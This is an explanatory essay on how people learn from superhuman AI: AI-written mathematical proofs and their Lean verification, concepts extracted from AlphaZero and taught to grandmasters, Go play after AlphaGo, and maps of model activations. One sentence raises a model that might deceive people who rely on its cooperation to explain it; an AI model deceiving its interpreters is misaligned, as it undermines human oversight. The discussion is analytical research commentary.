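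Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three papers with the sign error less than 24 hours after posting them. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair arguments or clarify conditions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation.

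Even this figure can mislead, because the code may prove less than the paper does. Xena gives the example of a manuscript that claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from section 5 of the manuscript. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive, and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the rest.

Mathematicians have to check the other manuscripts by reading them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. That would help readers judge the unformalised proofs, since a proof deserves more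 trust if the system that produced it usually succeeds.

Reading is slow because many of the manuscripts are badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In an article reprinted in Superinteressante as *“Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found the paper so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, thought the papers he looked at were better than the rest at citing other people's work.

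The Navier–Stokes proof of September has had more attention than any of these because it is a single argument about a famous problem. People can explain it in outline. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes a vortex that spirals in towards a centre and stretches along its axis, speeding up as it shrinks. Several terms in the equations become enormous but cancel one another exactly, so the outside force on the fluid can stay smooth while the speed goes to infinity. The official problem allows such a force. This outline doesn't show how the 166 pages establish these claims, and several research groups were still working through them in mid-October, according to The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026).

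The Lean code is of limited help to these groups because it doesn't always match the paper. Besides the extra derivative in one estimate, Bastounis and colleagues found a mismatch in how the proof handles pressure. The paper bounds an integral using one quantity, while the closest Lean theorem also uses a second quantity and reaches its bound by a different argument, so the two are hard to compare. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed a discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking.

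Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could translate every mathematical text into Lean faithfully, because ordinary mathematical writing is ambiguous. Specialists can still compare an individual paper with its code, and the argument implies that somebody has to.

OpenAI had overtaken Tristan Buckmaster's work on the problem. On 20 November he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper with a stronger claim, that the fluid breaks down with nothing pushing it from outside. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate. They had not released it a few days later, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes, so other mathematicians could not yet check the proof fully.

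### Seventeen million checked lines

On the same day, Alpöge announced a much bigger result. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians widely regarded as their most important unsolved problem. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. The hypothesis states that all the zeros, except for some that are well understood, have real part 1/2. In October OpenAI had claimed only that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

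Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no proof in the ordinary sense. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* reports that he tried to produce one, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At five minutes a page, a person would need about ten years of full-time work to read it.

The checking took about a day. Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all of them. The statement was the easiest part to check because experts had already added it to Mathlib and examined it there, so nobody had to trust Alpöge's version. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the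 end of the code was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one.

Sutherland ran further checks at MIT. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules (separate files of code) passed, and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a more general form of the hypothesis, for a family of functions related to the zeta function. Sutherland was more confident in the result than the referees of the Kepler proof were in theirs. He told Scientific American that the probability of something being wrong was "approximately zero", according to Xataka.

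The modules in this proof average about 97 lines, and a mathematician who knows Lean could read one in a sitting and follow what it does. The whole proof is split up this way, and a computer has verified every module, yet nobody understands the proof, including Alpöge. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his note, in which he says he is presenting the proof "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He also warns that his own summary of the parts Claude worked out might make no sense.

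He can offer a rough idea of the strategy. According to the note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler, related problem. That argument needs an ingredient that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a long chain of transformations, and Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X. Specialists can learn from this outline where to look, but not why a chain of that length works or what would happen with a shorter one.

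Someone could try to explain the proof with the method OpenAI used on novels, summarising the modules and then summarising the summaries. In groups of ten, it would take five rounds to reduce 175,187 modules to two summaries. But what happened to the hall clock could also happen to a lemma, if its importance showed only in combination with another lemma 100,000 modules away. It may be better to shorten the proof first. Alpöge admits that the code is full of material he should have cleaned up, and he expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler approach.

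In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador offers an interactive map of the fields of mathematics that the proof's steps belong to. The atlas also measures how often a step in one field uses a step from another. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that he generated the map automatically. The map could help specialists find the parts of the proof closest to their own knowledge, but a line between two fields doesn't explain what one contributes to the other.

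The certificate is valuable even without an explanation. Mathematicians have proved many results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop the condition. But hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis. James Maynard told The New York Times that mathematicians had really wanted to know why it was true, and by that measure the certificate adds very little. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand.

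Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, writing as Persiflage in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), welcomed the proof, though he tells his students that the goal of mathematics is understanding, not being first. He looks forward to learning about the argument as mathematicians collectively come to understand it. He and Conrad both think the proof still needs to be explained. Conrad thinks Alpöge should have explained more of it before publishing.

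Alessandro Maria Masullo's draft on the Riemann hypothesis is almost the reverse of Alpöge's proof. He wrote its roughly 900 pages without AI, and readers can ask him what any page is for, but no computer has certified his argument. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through the draft, which Masullo says is far from ready.

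Outside mathematics, people can't rely on a kernel to check an answer. Hindustan Times observes that in medicine or materials science, no software can certify an answer that nobody can explain. People in these fields still have to depend on experiments and on the kind of supervision that Wu and colleagues were trying to develop, which has all the weaknesses of summaries and debates.

### What a proof is for

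In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston described the difference between a correct proof and an understood one. He used the example of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through a huge number of cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought this was because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

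Thurston thought that understanding a concept meant having several ways to think about it. A derivative, for example, is the slope of a curve at a point, the speed of a moving object, and the best straight-line approximation to a function near a given value. A student can learn the formal definition and check proofs that use it without having any of these ideas, but will then struggle with a new problem that requires one of them. A Lean proof contains the formal definition and every step that follows from it, but its author doesn't have to include the ideas.

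Thurston also gave a warning from his own career that fits the autumn of 2026. In the 1970s he proved theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, so fast that he soon dominated the subject. He wrote for people who already knew the background. Within a few years most other mathematicians had left the field, though it still had plenty of interesting questions. When he later worked on the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought, and the subject grew. A company that releases hundreds of hard-to-read results in one day risks driving mathematicians away, as Thurston's early work did. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results.

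Splitting a proof up for a computer has helped people understand it in at least one case. In 2020 Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn challenged Lean users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he wasn't completely sure of the proof. Johan Commelin led the work, using a blueprint. In *Half a year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2021), Scholze says he could never keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once, and he suspected that readers had the same trouble. Lean displayed the current goal at every stage, so Commelin could formalise the argument while seeing only a step or two ahead.

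Along the way, Commelin noticed that a complicated ingredient could be replaced by a simpler one. Thinking about why, Scholze saw that the proof worked by turning a problem about real numbers into an easier one about whole numbers, which he hadn't realised when he wrote it. He learned this because people spent months dividing the argument themselves and asking what each part did. He could not have learned it just from the computer confirming that the proof was correct.

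Mathematicians have only begun to do this for the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft that explains the methods in Alpöge's proof, and Alpöge has promised to write the argument out properly. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize.

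## What chess and Go players have learned from superhuman programs

Chess and Go players have had longer than mathematicians to learn from machines that outperform them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. Games also make it fairly easy to test whether someone has learned from a program, because a player who has grasped one of its ideas should be able to find its move in a position they have never seen.

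For years players mostly learned by having a program evaluate a position and then working out the reasons for themselves. This tends to reveal only the kinds of idea people already look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched a chess network for ideas without deciding in advance what to look for, and then tried to teach the ideas they found to four grandmasters.

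The network belongs to AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then plays out many possible continuations, and AlphaZero chooses the move that leads to the best ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations, so much of what it learned is familiar. Schut and colleagues looked instead for concepts that only the machine had.

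### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the network's activations, much like the features in a language model. But their directions had to account for a whole plan, which in chess takes several moves.

The researchers began with positions that were likely to involve advanced ideas. They took two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, one rated 75 points higher than the other, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves, because AlphaZero had probably learned whatever caused the difference late in training.

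For each position, Schut and colleagues took the line of play that AlphaZero's search rated best and another that it had explored but rated worse. They then looked for a direction in the network's activation space along which the activation for each position in the better line has a higher value than the activation for the corresponding position in the worse line.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers. The activations are (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 4, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 5, 2) and then (1, 6, 1) along the worse line. At both steps, only the first number is higher on the preferred line, so the direction (1, 0, 0) separates the two lines. Some good plans work by preventing something, so Schut and colleagues also looked for directions with lower values on the preferred line.

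In one of the layers they studied, an activation has 16,384 numbers, so countless directions would separate any single pair of lines. To narrow the choice, they compared the preferred line with several worse ones, which branched off from it at different moves, and favoured directions that use as few of the numbers as possible.

They chose that layer because its activations seemed to contain something extra for AlphaZero's games. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted the independent directions needed to represent each set of activations. The count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. By the same measure, the positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied than the grandmasters', so the difference arose in how the network processed them. This is still only indirect evidence of machine-only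 concepts, because the number of directions doesn't correspond directly to the number of concepts.

### Filtering out what is familiar or useless

Many directions found this way represent ideas that players already know, or apply only to the position they came from. To sort them, Schut and colleagues first looked for more examples of each direction, meaning other positions where it also separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. These examples are like a set of chess puzzles that share a theme nobody has named.

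The researchers then tried to teach each concept to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than one in five of the puzzles. They trained it to match the finished version's moves on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Because any moves from a stronger player might help, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students learned considerably more from the concept puzzles. After 50 passes through a small set of them, students played these positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of self-play training.

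The teaching stage removed 97.6% of the candidate directions. Schut and colleagues then measured how closely they could rebuild each remaining candidate by combining the main directions found in grandmasters' games, and by combining the same number from AlphaZero's games. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match for every number of directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the teaching stage and 17 or 18 would survive both stages.

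These figures count the directions that one search procedure produced, many of which may have represented nothing useful, so they don't show that 98% of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. No person took part in the filtering, and the procedure dropped candidates when it couldn't find a suitable student that didn't already know the concept. Some of AlphaZero's knowledge may also not correspond to a single direction, in which case it never became a candidate. Nobody knows what share of the network's knowledge the surviving concepts represent.

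Passing the novelty filter also doesn't prove that no player has ever had the idea. A concept passes if the representations of grandmasters' games in AlphaZero's network capture it poorly. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may resemble familiar ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage, and think the novelty may lie in where and how AlphaZero applies them.

### Testing four grandmasters

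The experiment with people had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculated continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues split the puzzles randomly between the first and last phases. They didn't name the concepts or tell the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

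In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that players had two hours for the first phase, one for studying and two for the last. They thank Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world titles in some form of chess. Neither version shows which player got which score.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
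|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The journal article gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, but the scores beside it differ by nine points. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept.

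Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which would put it far beyond chance but looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain is then no more than about 2.7 standard errors above zero. Chance alone would seldom produce a gain that large, but the result is much less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

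The bigger weakness is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising computer moves may start looking for surprising moves in general. The researchers mention this possibility and argue that it matters less for grandmasters, who look for unobvious moves all the time. That is plausible, but they could have tested it as they did with the student network, by giving some players random positions from AlphaZero's games to study. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the players learned a particular concept or got used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers also didn't test whether the players remembered anything a month later.

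### What the grandmasters learned

In one of the puzzles, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up where the grandmaster put it, but the pawn move has weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, usually a terrible exchange, and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

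The grandmaster was surprised to see two old ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, used together, and to see White calmly continue developing pieces after the sacrifice. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they followed the plans once they had seen them. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one player described a plan as useful but "not natural". That player explained that a quiet queen move prevented an enemy knight move, protected a pawn and prepared a later pawn advance. This explanation would help the player work out what would change if the pawn stood elsewhere.

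Nobody could explain the concept as a whole in the same way. Schut and colleagues describe it as using threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, but admit that this may not capture it fully and that a reader may not see what its puzzles have in common. When they mapped its connections to known concepts, they found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which narrow down the subject but don't define the concept.

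The grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's choices and could give reasons for some of them. They had extraordinary advantages, including the huge stock of patterns that chess masters carry in memory. The experiment suggests that people can learn some machine-only concepts from examples alone, before anyone has put them into words. It is much weaker evidence that an ordinary club player could learn them, or that examples would be enough in a field where people can't recognise a good result when they see one.

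### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go provides better evidence of what happens to a whole profession, which four players studying for an hour can't show. Archives hold decades of professional Go games, and programs became superhuman quite suddenly.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. They rated a decision as better when the difference was smaller. Decision quality had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals also began to depart earlier and more often from sequences that earlier players had used, and these new moves tended to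 be better.

Their measure rewards agreement with a program, so a professional who memorised the openings a program plays most often would score well without understanding them. That may not be a flaw, since the program's moves do win more games, but it makes the study mainly evidence that professionals play better, and only weak evidence about how well they understand why those moves work.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines how difficult a position players are willing to enter. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to enclose territory and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. A board often holds several unfinished fights at once. Sometimes a player can deal with each fight separately, but sometimes a stone that helps in one also changes the others. The paper calls this entanglement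 "tension".

They measured the tension using KataGo, a free Go program that predicts which player will end up owning each point on the board. They divided the board into groups of connected stones and disputed empty areas. Then they added a stone at a random empty point, noted how KataGo's predictions changed, and repeated this with other points. If the predictions for two groups tended to change together, they linked the groups, more strongly if the groups were close to each other. They linked groups to disputed areas in a similar way. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the whole network, a single number that is high when many parts of the board depend strongly on one another.

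For example, suppose that a board has four groups and every link has a strength of 1. If the groups form two separate pairs, the tension is 1. If each group is linked to all three others, the tension is 3. A player can decompose the first board by thinking about one pair at a time. On the second, the player has to consider all four groups together, which is similar to what Halford's participants couldn't handle when several variables interacted.

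Cerioli and colleagues calculated the tension after every move in major professional tournaments from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was fairly steady until 2007 and began to rise after 2008. It was highest from 2016 to 2019, just after AlphaGo's victory, and has since settled above its level in the early 2000s. Games played by Leela Zero, a strong neural program that they ran with limited search, have slightly more tension than those of modern professionals.

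Professionals have probably changed their style, since general improvement can't easily explain the rise in tension. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, because beginners get into tangled close-quarters fights that experts avoid. Modern professionals don't play like beginners, yet their games have more tension than those of their predecessors.

### How much of the change came from AI

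Cerioli and colleagues attribute the change to AI, which they think has served as "cognitive scaffolding" that helps players overcome old habits and stop simplifying positions too early. Their measurements are consistent with this, but they didn't know how much any player trained with a program, and they didn't follow individual players before and after they started using one.

The timing is also a problem, because the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues point out that it coincides with the first Go programs, such as Crazy Stone, to use the search method AlphaGo later adopted. But in 2008 Crazy Stone needed a head start of seven or eight stones to beat a professional, so professionals could have learned little from its style. Something else must have contributed to the early part of the rise, perhaps a change in fashion or in who was reaching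 the top tournaments. The acceleration around 2016 is much better evidence of AI's influence.

Cerioli and colleagues also studied tournaments between Go programs of varying strength. The programs tend to play far from the previous move and avoid contact with enemy stones. Since 2016, professionals have instead shifted slightly towards playing closer to the previous move and making more contact, so the higher tension probably didn't come from simply copying where programs put their stones. Players may have absorbed something deeper from the programs, but the change could also have had little to do with them.

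Error rates in Go give clearer evidence of a limit. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if, by KataGo's estimate, it lost the player more than three points compared with the best move. In games that were still close, the human error rate rose steadily through the late middlegame, when unfinished fights accumulate, while the programs' rate seemed to stay low throughout. The comparison is rough, because the programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength and the errors were identified using another program. Even so, it suggests that professionals have learned to enter more complicated positions than they used to and still find them harder to handle than programs do. They may know from a program that a complicated position is good for them without being able to foresee everything that follows from each move.

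Learning from the same programs may also make people play more alike. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier research that found players converging on fewer patterns after AI arrived, as well as the work that found more novelty. Both findings could be true if professionals replaced the old openings with the same new ones.

### Passing a machine's discovery from person to person

Professional Go players can consult a program whenever they like. People gain knowledge of their own from a machine only if they can keep it and pass it on after the machine is gone. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, using 1,155 participants and a puzzle designed so that people would get it wrong.

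The puzzle was a network of nodes joined by links. Following a link won or lost a stated number of points, from a loss of 50 to a gain of 400, and each player had ten moves. The links worth 400 could be reached only by taking early losses. Most people avoid early losses, so they never found out what came after them. A simple learning program could find the better strategy in a few minutes. It practised on 1,000 networks in five minutes, while people got through six.

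Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half the populations were entirely human. In the other half, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs, and all later players were human. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They knew that some might be machines but not which ones. They watched their chosen player's moves on a network, copied them, and then played on their own. Every network was different, so they had to learn a strategy rather than memorise a route.

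In the human-only populations, one of the 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose to learn from a machine. Six of these 15 populations learned the strategy and then lost it, but the other nine had it in every generation, including the last, whose members had never seen a machine play.

In each generation of learners in the mixed populations, between 30% and 50% wrote that they were deliberately accepting losses, even though they knew that nobody in the next generation would read this. These explanations are better evidence of understanding than a high score, because they include the reason why the strategy works. The mixed populations' advantage over the human-only ones shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to about 229 in the fourth.

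Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that people can adopt and retain a machine's discovery if it is hard for them to make themselves, reasonably easy to learn and visibly successful. In a computer simulation of the experiment, adding machines did not help if learners chose their teachers at random instead of by score. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a success that hasn't led to this kind of learning. Biologists use its predictions but haven't yet gained new intuitions from it about how proteins fold.

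The winning strategy in the experiment can be stated in one sentence, "accept losses now to reach bigger rewards later", and every player could see the scores. The concepts from AlphaZero can't be stated so simply, and it took some of the best players in the world to learn them. The experiment is therefore encouraging about simple ideas that people overlook because of a bias, but it has little bearing on complicated ones.

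### New words and models that teach

Schut and colleagues avoided the problem of language by teaching with examples. They suggest that a new concept may need a new word, because any description in existing words will make it sound like something people already know. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and learn from its replies why their ideas fail.

Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, has since helped develop both suggestions for language models. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim propose that people and AI systems share new words. Some would name human concepts that people want a model to grasp precisely, and others would name machine concepts that people need to learn.

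Hewitt and colleagues add an invented word to a language model's vocabulary, assign it its own list of numbers, and train only that list on examples of the concept the word should represent. People can then use the word in a request like any other. The researchers made one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes the answers more varied.

These are human concepts that people understood already. A follow-up with Oyvind Tafjord, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), comes closer to teaching people something. After training a word, Hewitt and colleagues asked the model to describe its meaning in plain English. They tested the descriptions by using them in place of the word in new requests, and some had the same effect. The model also produced supposed synonyms that look unrelated to a human reader but change its behaviour in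 much the same way, so a word's effect on the model doesn't always match what the word means to people.

These tests measure whether a word changes what the model does, not whether a person who learns the word can then predict the model better, as the grandmasters could. In the experiment by Lage and colleagues, participants took longer when explanations used unfamiliar names, so a neologism would probably have to become as familiar as a chess player's "fork" or "pin" before it saved anyone effort.

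In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose that a language model should act as a tutor. Over a long conversation, the model would estimate what the user knows and choose explanations to suit, and the user would gradually come to understand the model better. It could notice when the user had misunderstood an idea and try another example, which a printed set of chess puzzles can't do.

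Kim and colleagues argue for this approach but don't report an experiment. They accept that it gives up completeness and that it is a poor choice for high-stakes decisions about a model that might be deceiving people, because it depends on the model's cooperation. They also expect it to be hard to evaluate. Each user's replies shape what the model does next, so no two people receive the same lesson, and a good result may be due as much to the user as to the model. Researchers could start by adapting the three phases of the grandmaster study. They could ask people to predict a model's answers to some questions, let them talk to it, and then test them on new questions. A comparison group would spend the same time reading ordinary answers from the same model instead of talking to it.

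## Drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions

Puzzles and invented words teach people one concept at a time, but a single layer of a language model can have tens of thousands of features. A flat map is meant to show many of them at once. A program plots each activation or feature as a point on a page, keeping points close together as far as possible if they were close in the original space, which has thousands of dimensions. A reader can then look for clusters, gaps and outliers.

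### How a program flattens a space

The simplest common method is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and plots each point by its position along these two.

Suppose that six points have the coordinates (10, 0, 0), (−10, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0), (0, −5, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). To draw them in two dimensions, principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the first two coordinates and drops the third. The map preserves 99% of the variation, but the last two points, which are two units apart, land on the same spot. PCA preserves less when the variation is spread evenly across many directions. If data vary equally in 100 directions, a two-dimensional map preserves only 2% of the variation.

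Most maps of activations instead use t-SNE or UMAP, which focus on keeping neighbouring points together. t-SNE gives every pair of points a similarity score that falls quickly with distance. It adjusts the scale around each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a number the analyst chooses. It then scores the pairs by their positions on the page and moves the points in small steps to make the two sets of scores match as closely as possible. It penalises separating two close neighbours far more than putting two distant points too near each other. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together on the page and pushes others apart. Analysts often use PCA to reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions before running t-SNE or UMAP.

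Both methods lose much of the data's other structure to keep neighbours together. Because t-SNE changes its scale from place to place, a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size, and the width of the gap between them means little. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists known faults of such maps, including exaggerated differences between clusters and paths that don't exist in the data.

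### From image patches to language-model features

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded the activation for one randomly chosen patch of each. They then used UMAP to plot the activations as points in two dimensions. A million points would be unreadable, so they laid a grid over them and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, a program generated a picture that would produce a similar activation in the network, and they used this picture as the cell's icon.

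In the atlas of one of the middle layers, animal heads fill the top left. Fur is below them, followed by legs and feet, then bare ground, then beaches and open water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. A reader can trace a smooth path from water to rocky cliffs, but Carter and colleagues warn that they drew such paths on the flat map and don't know what the paths correspond to in the original space.

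They also used the method to predict how the network would behave. To compare "grey whale" with "great white shark", they plotted activations from left to right by how strongly each favoured one category over the other, and used t-SNE only for the vertical positions. One icon seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. So they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified it as a great white shark. When they made the baseball bigger, the network classified the photograph as a baseball.

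Carter and colleagues tested ten patches of this kind on 1,000 photographs each, and about two in five photographs switched to the predicted category. They note that not every comparison yields a patch that works. Still, people looked at a picture of a network's activations and correctly predicted how adding a patch would change the network's output, which shows real but narrow understanding. The icons and the left-to-right axis, which had a definite meaning, probably helped them more than the distances on the page.

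Maps of language models usually show features found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a very large set. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) maps features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model for which about 65,000 features per layer are publicly available. It includes only features related to a chosen list of words. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed together in early layers and formed separate groups in deeper ones.

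Yan and colleagues also found that UMAP's flat map distorted the distance between two features about music albums, which were each other's nearest neighbours in the full space. They therefore put a second diagram beside the map. To make it, they covered the features with small overlapping balls in the original space, drew a node for each ball, and joined two nodes if their balls shared a feature. One node held features for sugar, honey and bees, connecting the topics of food and animals.

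In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) built a zoomable map of 36,864 features from the language model SmolLM2. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from the passages that activated it most, then arranged the features by how similar their descriptions were. Features close together on the map therefore have similar descriptions, but SmolLM2 may not represent them similarly.

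One group of 20 features includes programming symbols, list separators and placeholder marks such as pairs of double angle brackets. But the instructions to GPT-5 mini used double angle brackets to mark the words that activated a feature, and several descriptions mention the brackets as if they had been in the original text. Part of the map therefore seems to reflect how the researchers labelled their data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, avoids this problem by mapping the feature directions themselves, and uses the map only for exploration.

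### Why a page has too little room

Better software could fix the labels, but it couldn't make all the distances right. In three dimensions, four points can all be the same distance apart, at the corners of a pyramid with four triangular faces, but on a page only three can. If someone flattens the four into a square and keeps the sides the right length, the diagonals are about 41% too long. In general, n points equally far apart need n − 1 dimensions.

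Points that are all nearly the same distance apart are common in large networks. Random directions in a space of 12,288 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so if 1,000 arrows of equal length start at one point and go in random directions, most pairs of tips are the same distance apart to within 1%. A network's features aren't random, but many of them have little to do with one another.

The area of a page limits how well any map could show 1,000 equidistant points. Let the smallest distance on the page be 1 and the largest D, and draw a circle of radius ½ around every point. The circles don't overlap, because their centres are at least 1 apart. Together they have an area of 1,000 × π/4, or about 785. Equal circles can fill at most 90.7% of a region, so the region that holds them must have an area of at least 866. No two places in it need be more than D + 1 apart, and the largest area that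 such a region can have is that of a circle with diameter D + 1. So

π(D + 1)² / 4 ≥ 866,

and D is at least about 32. Even on the best possible map, one pair of points looks 32 times as far apart as another pair with the same true distance. For 10,000 points the figure is about 104. A headset that shows a map in three dimensions helps, but the same argument with volumes still gives a ratio of at least 9 for 1,000 points.

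The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a number of dimensions that is always enough. It guarantees that any n points can go into k dimensions without any squared distance changing by more than a fraction ε, provided that

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

For 1,000 points and an error of 10%, k is about 5,900. The proof projects the points onto k random directions. Each direction gives a rough estimate of every squared distance, and averaging k estimates reduces the error. With k this large, there is some chance that the averages for all 499,500 pairs are within 10%, so at least one suitable projection exists.

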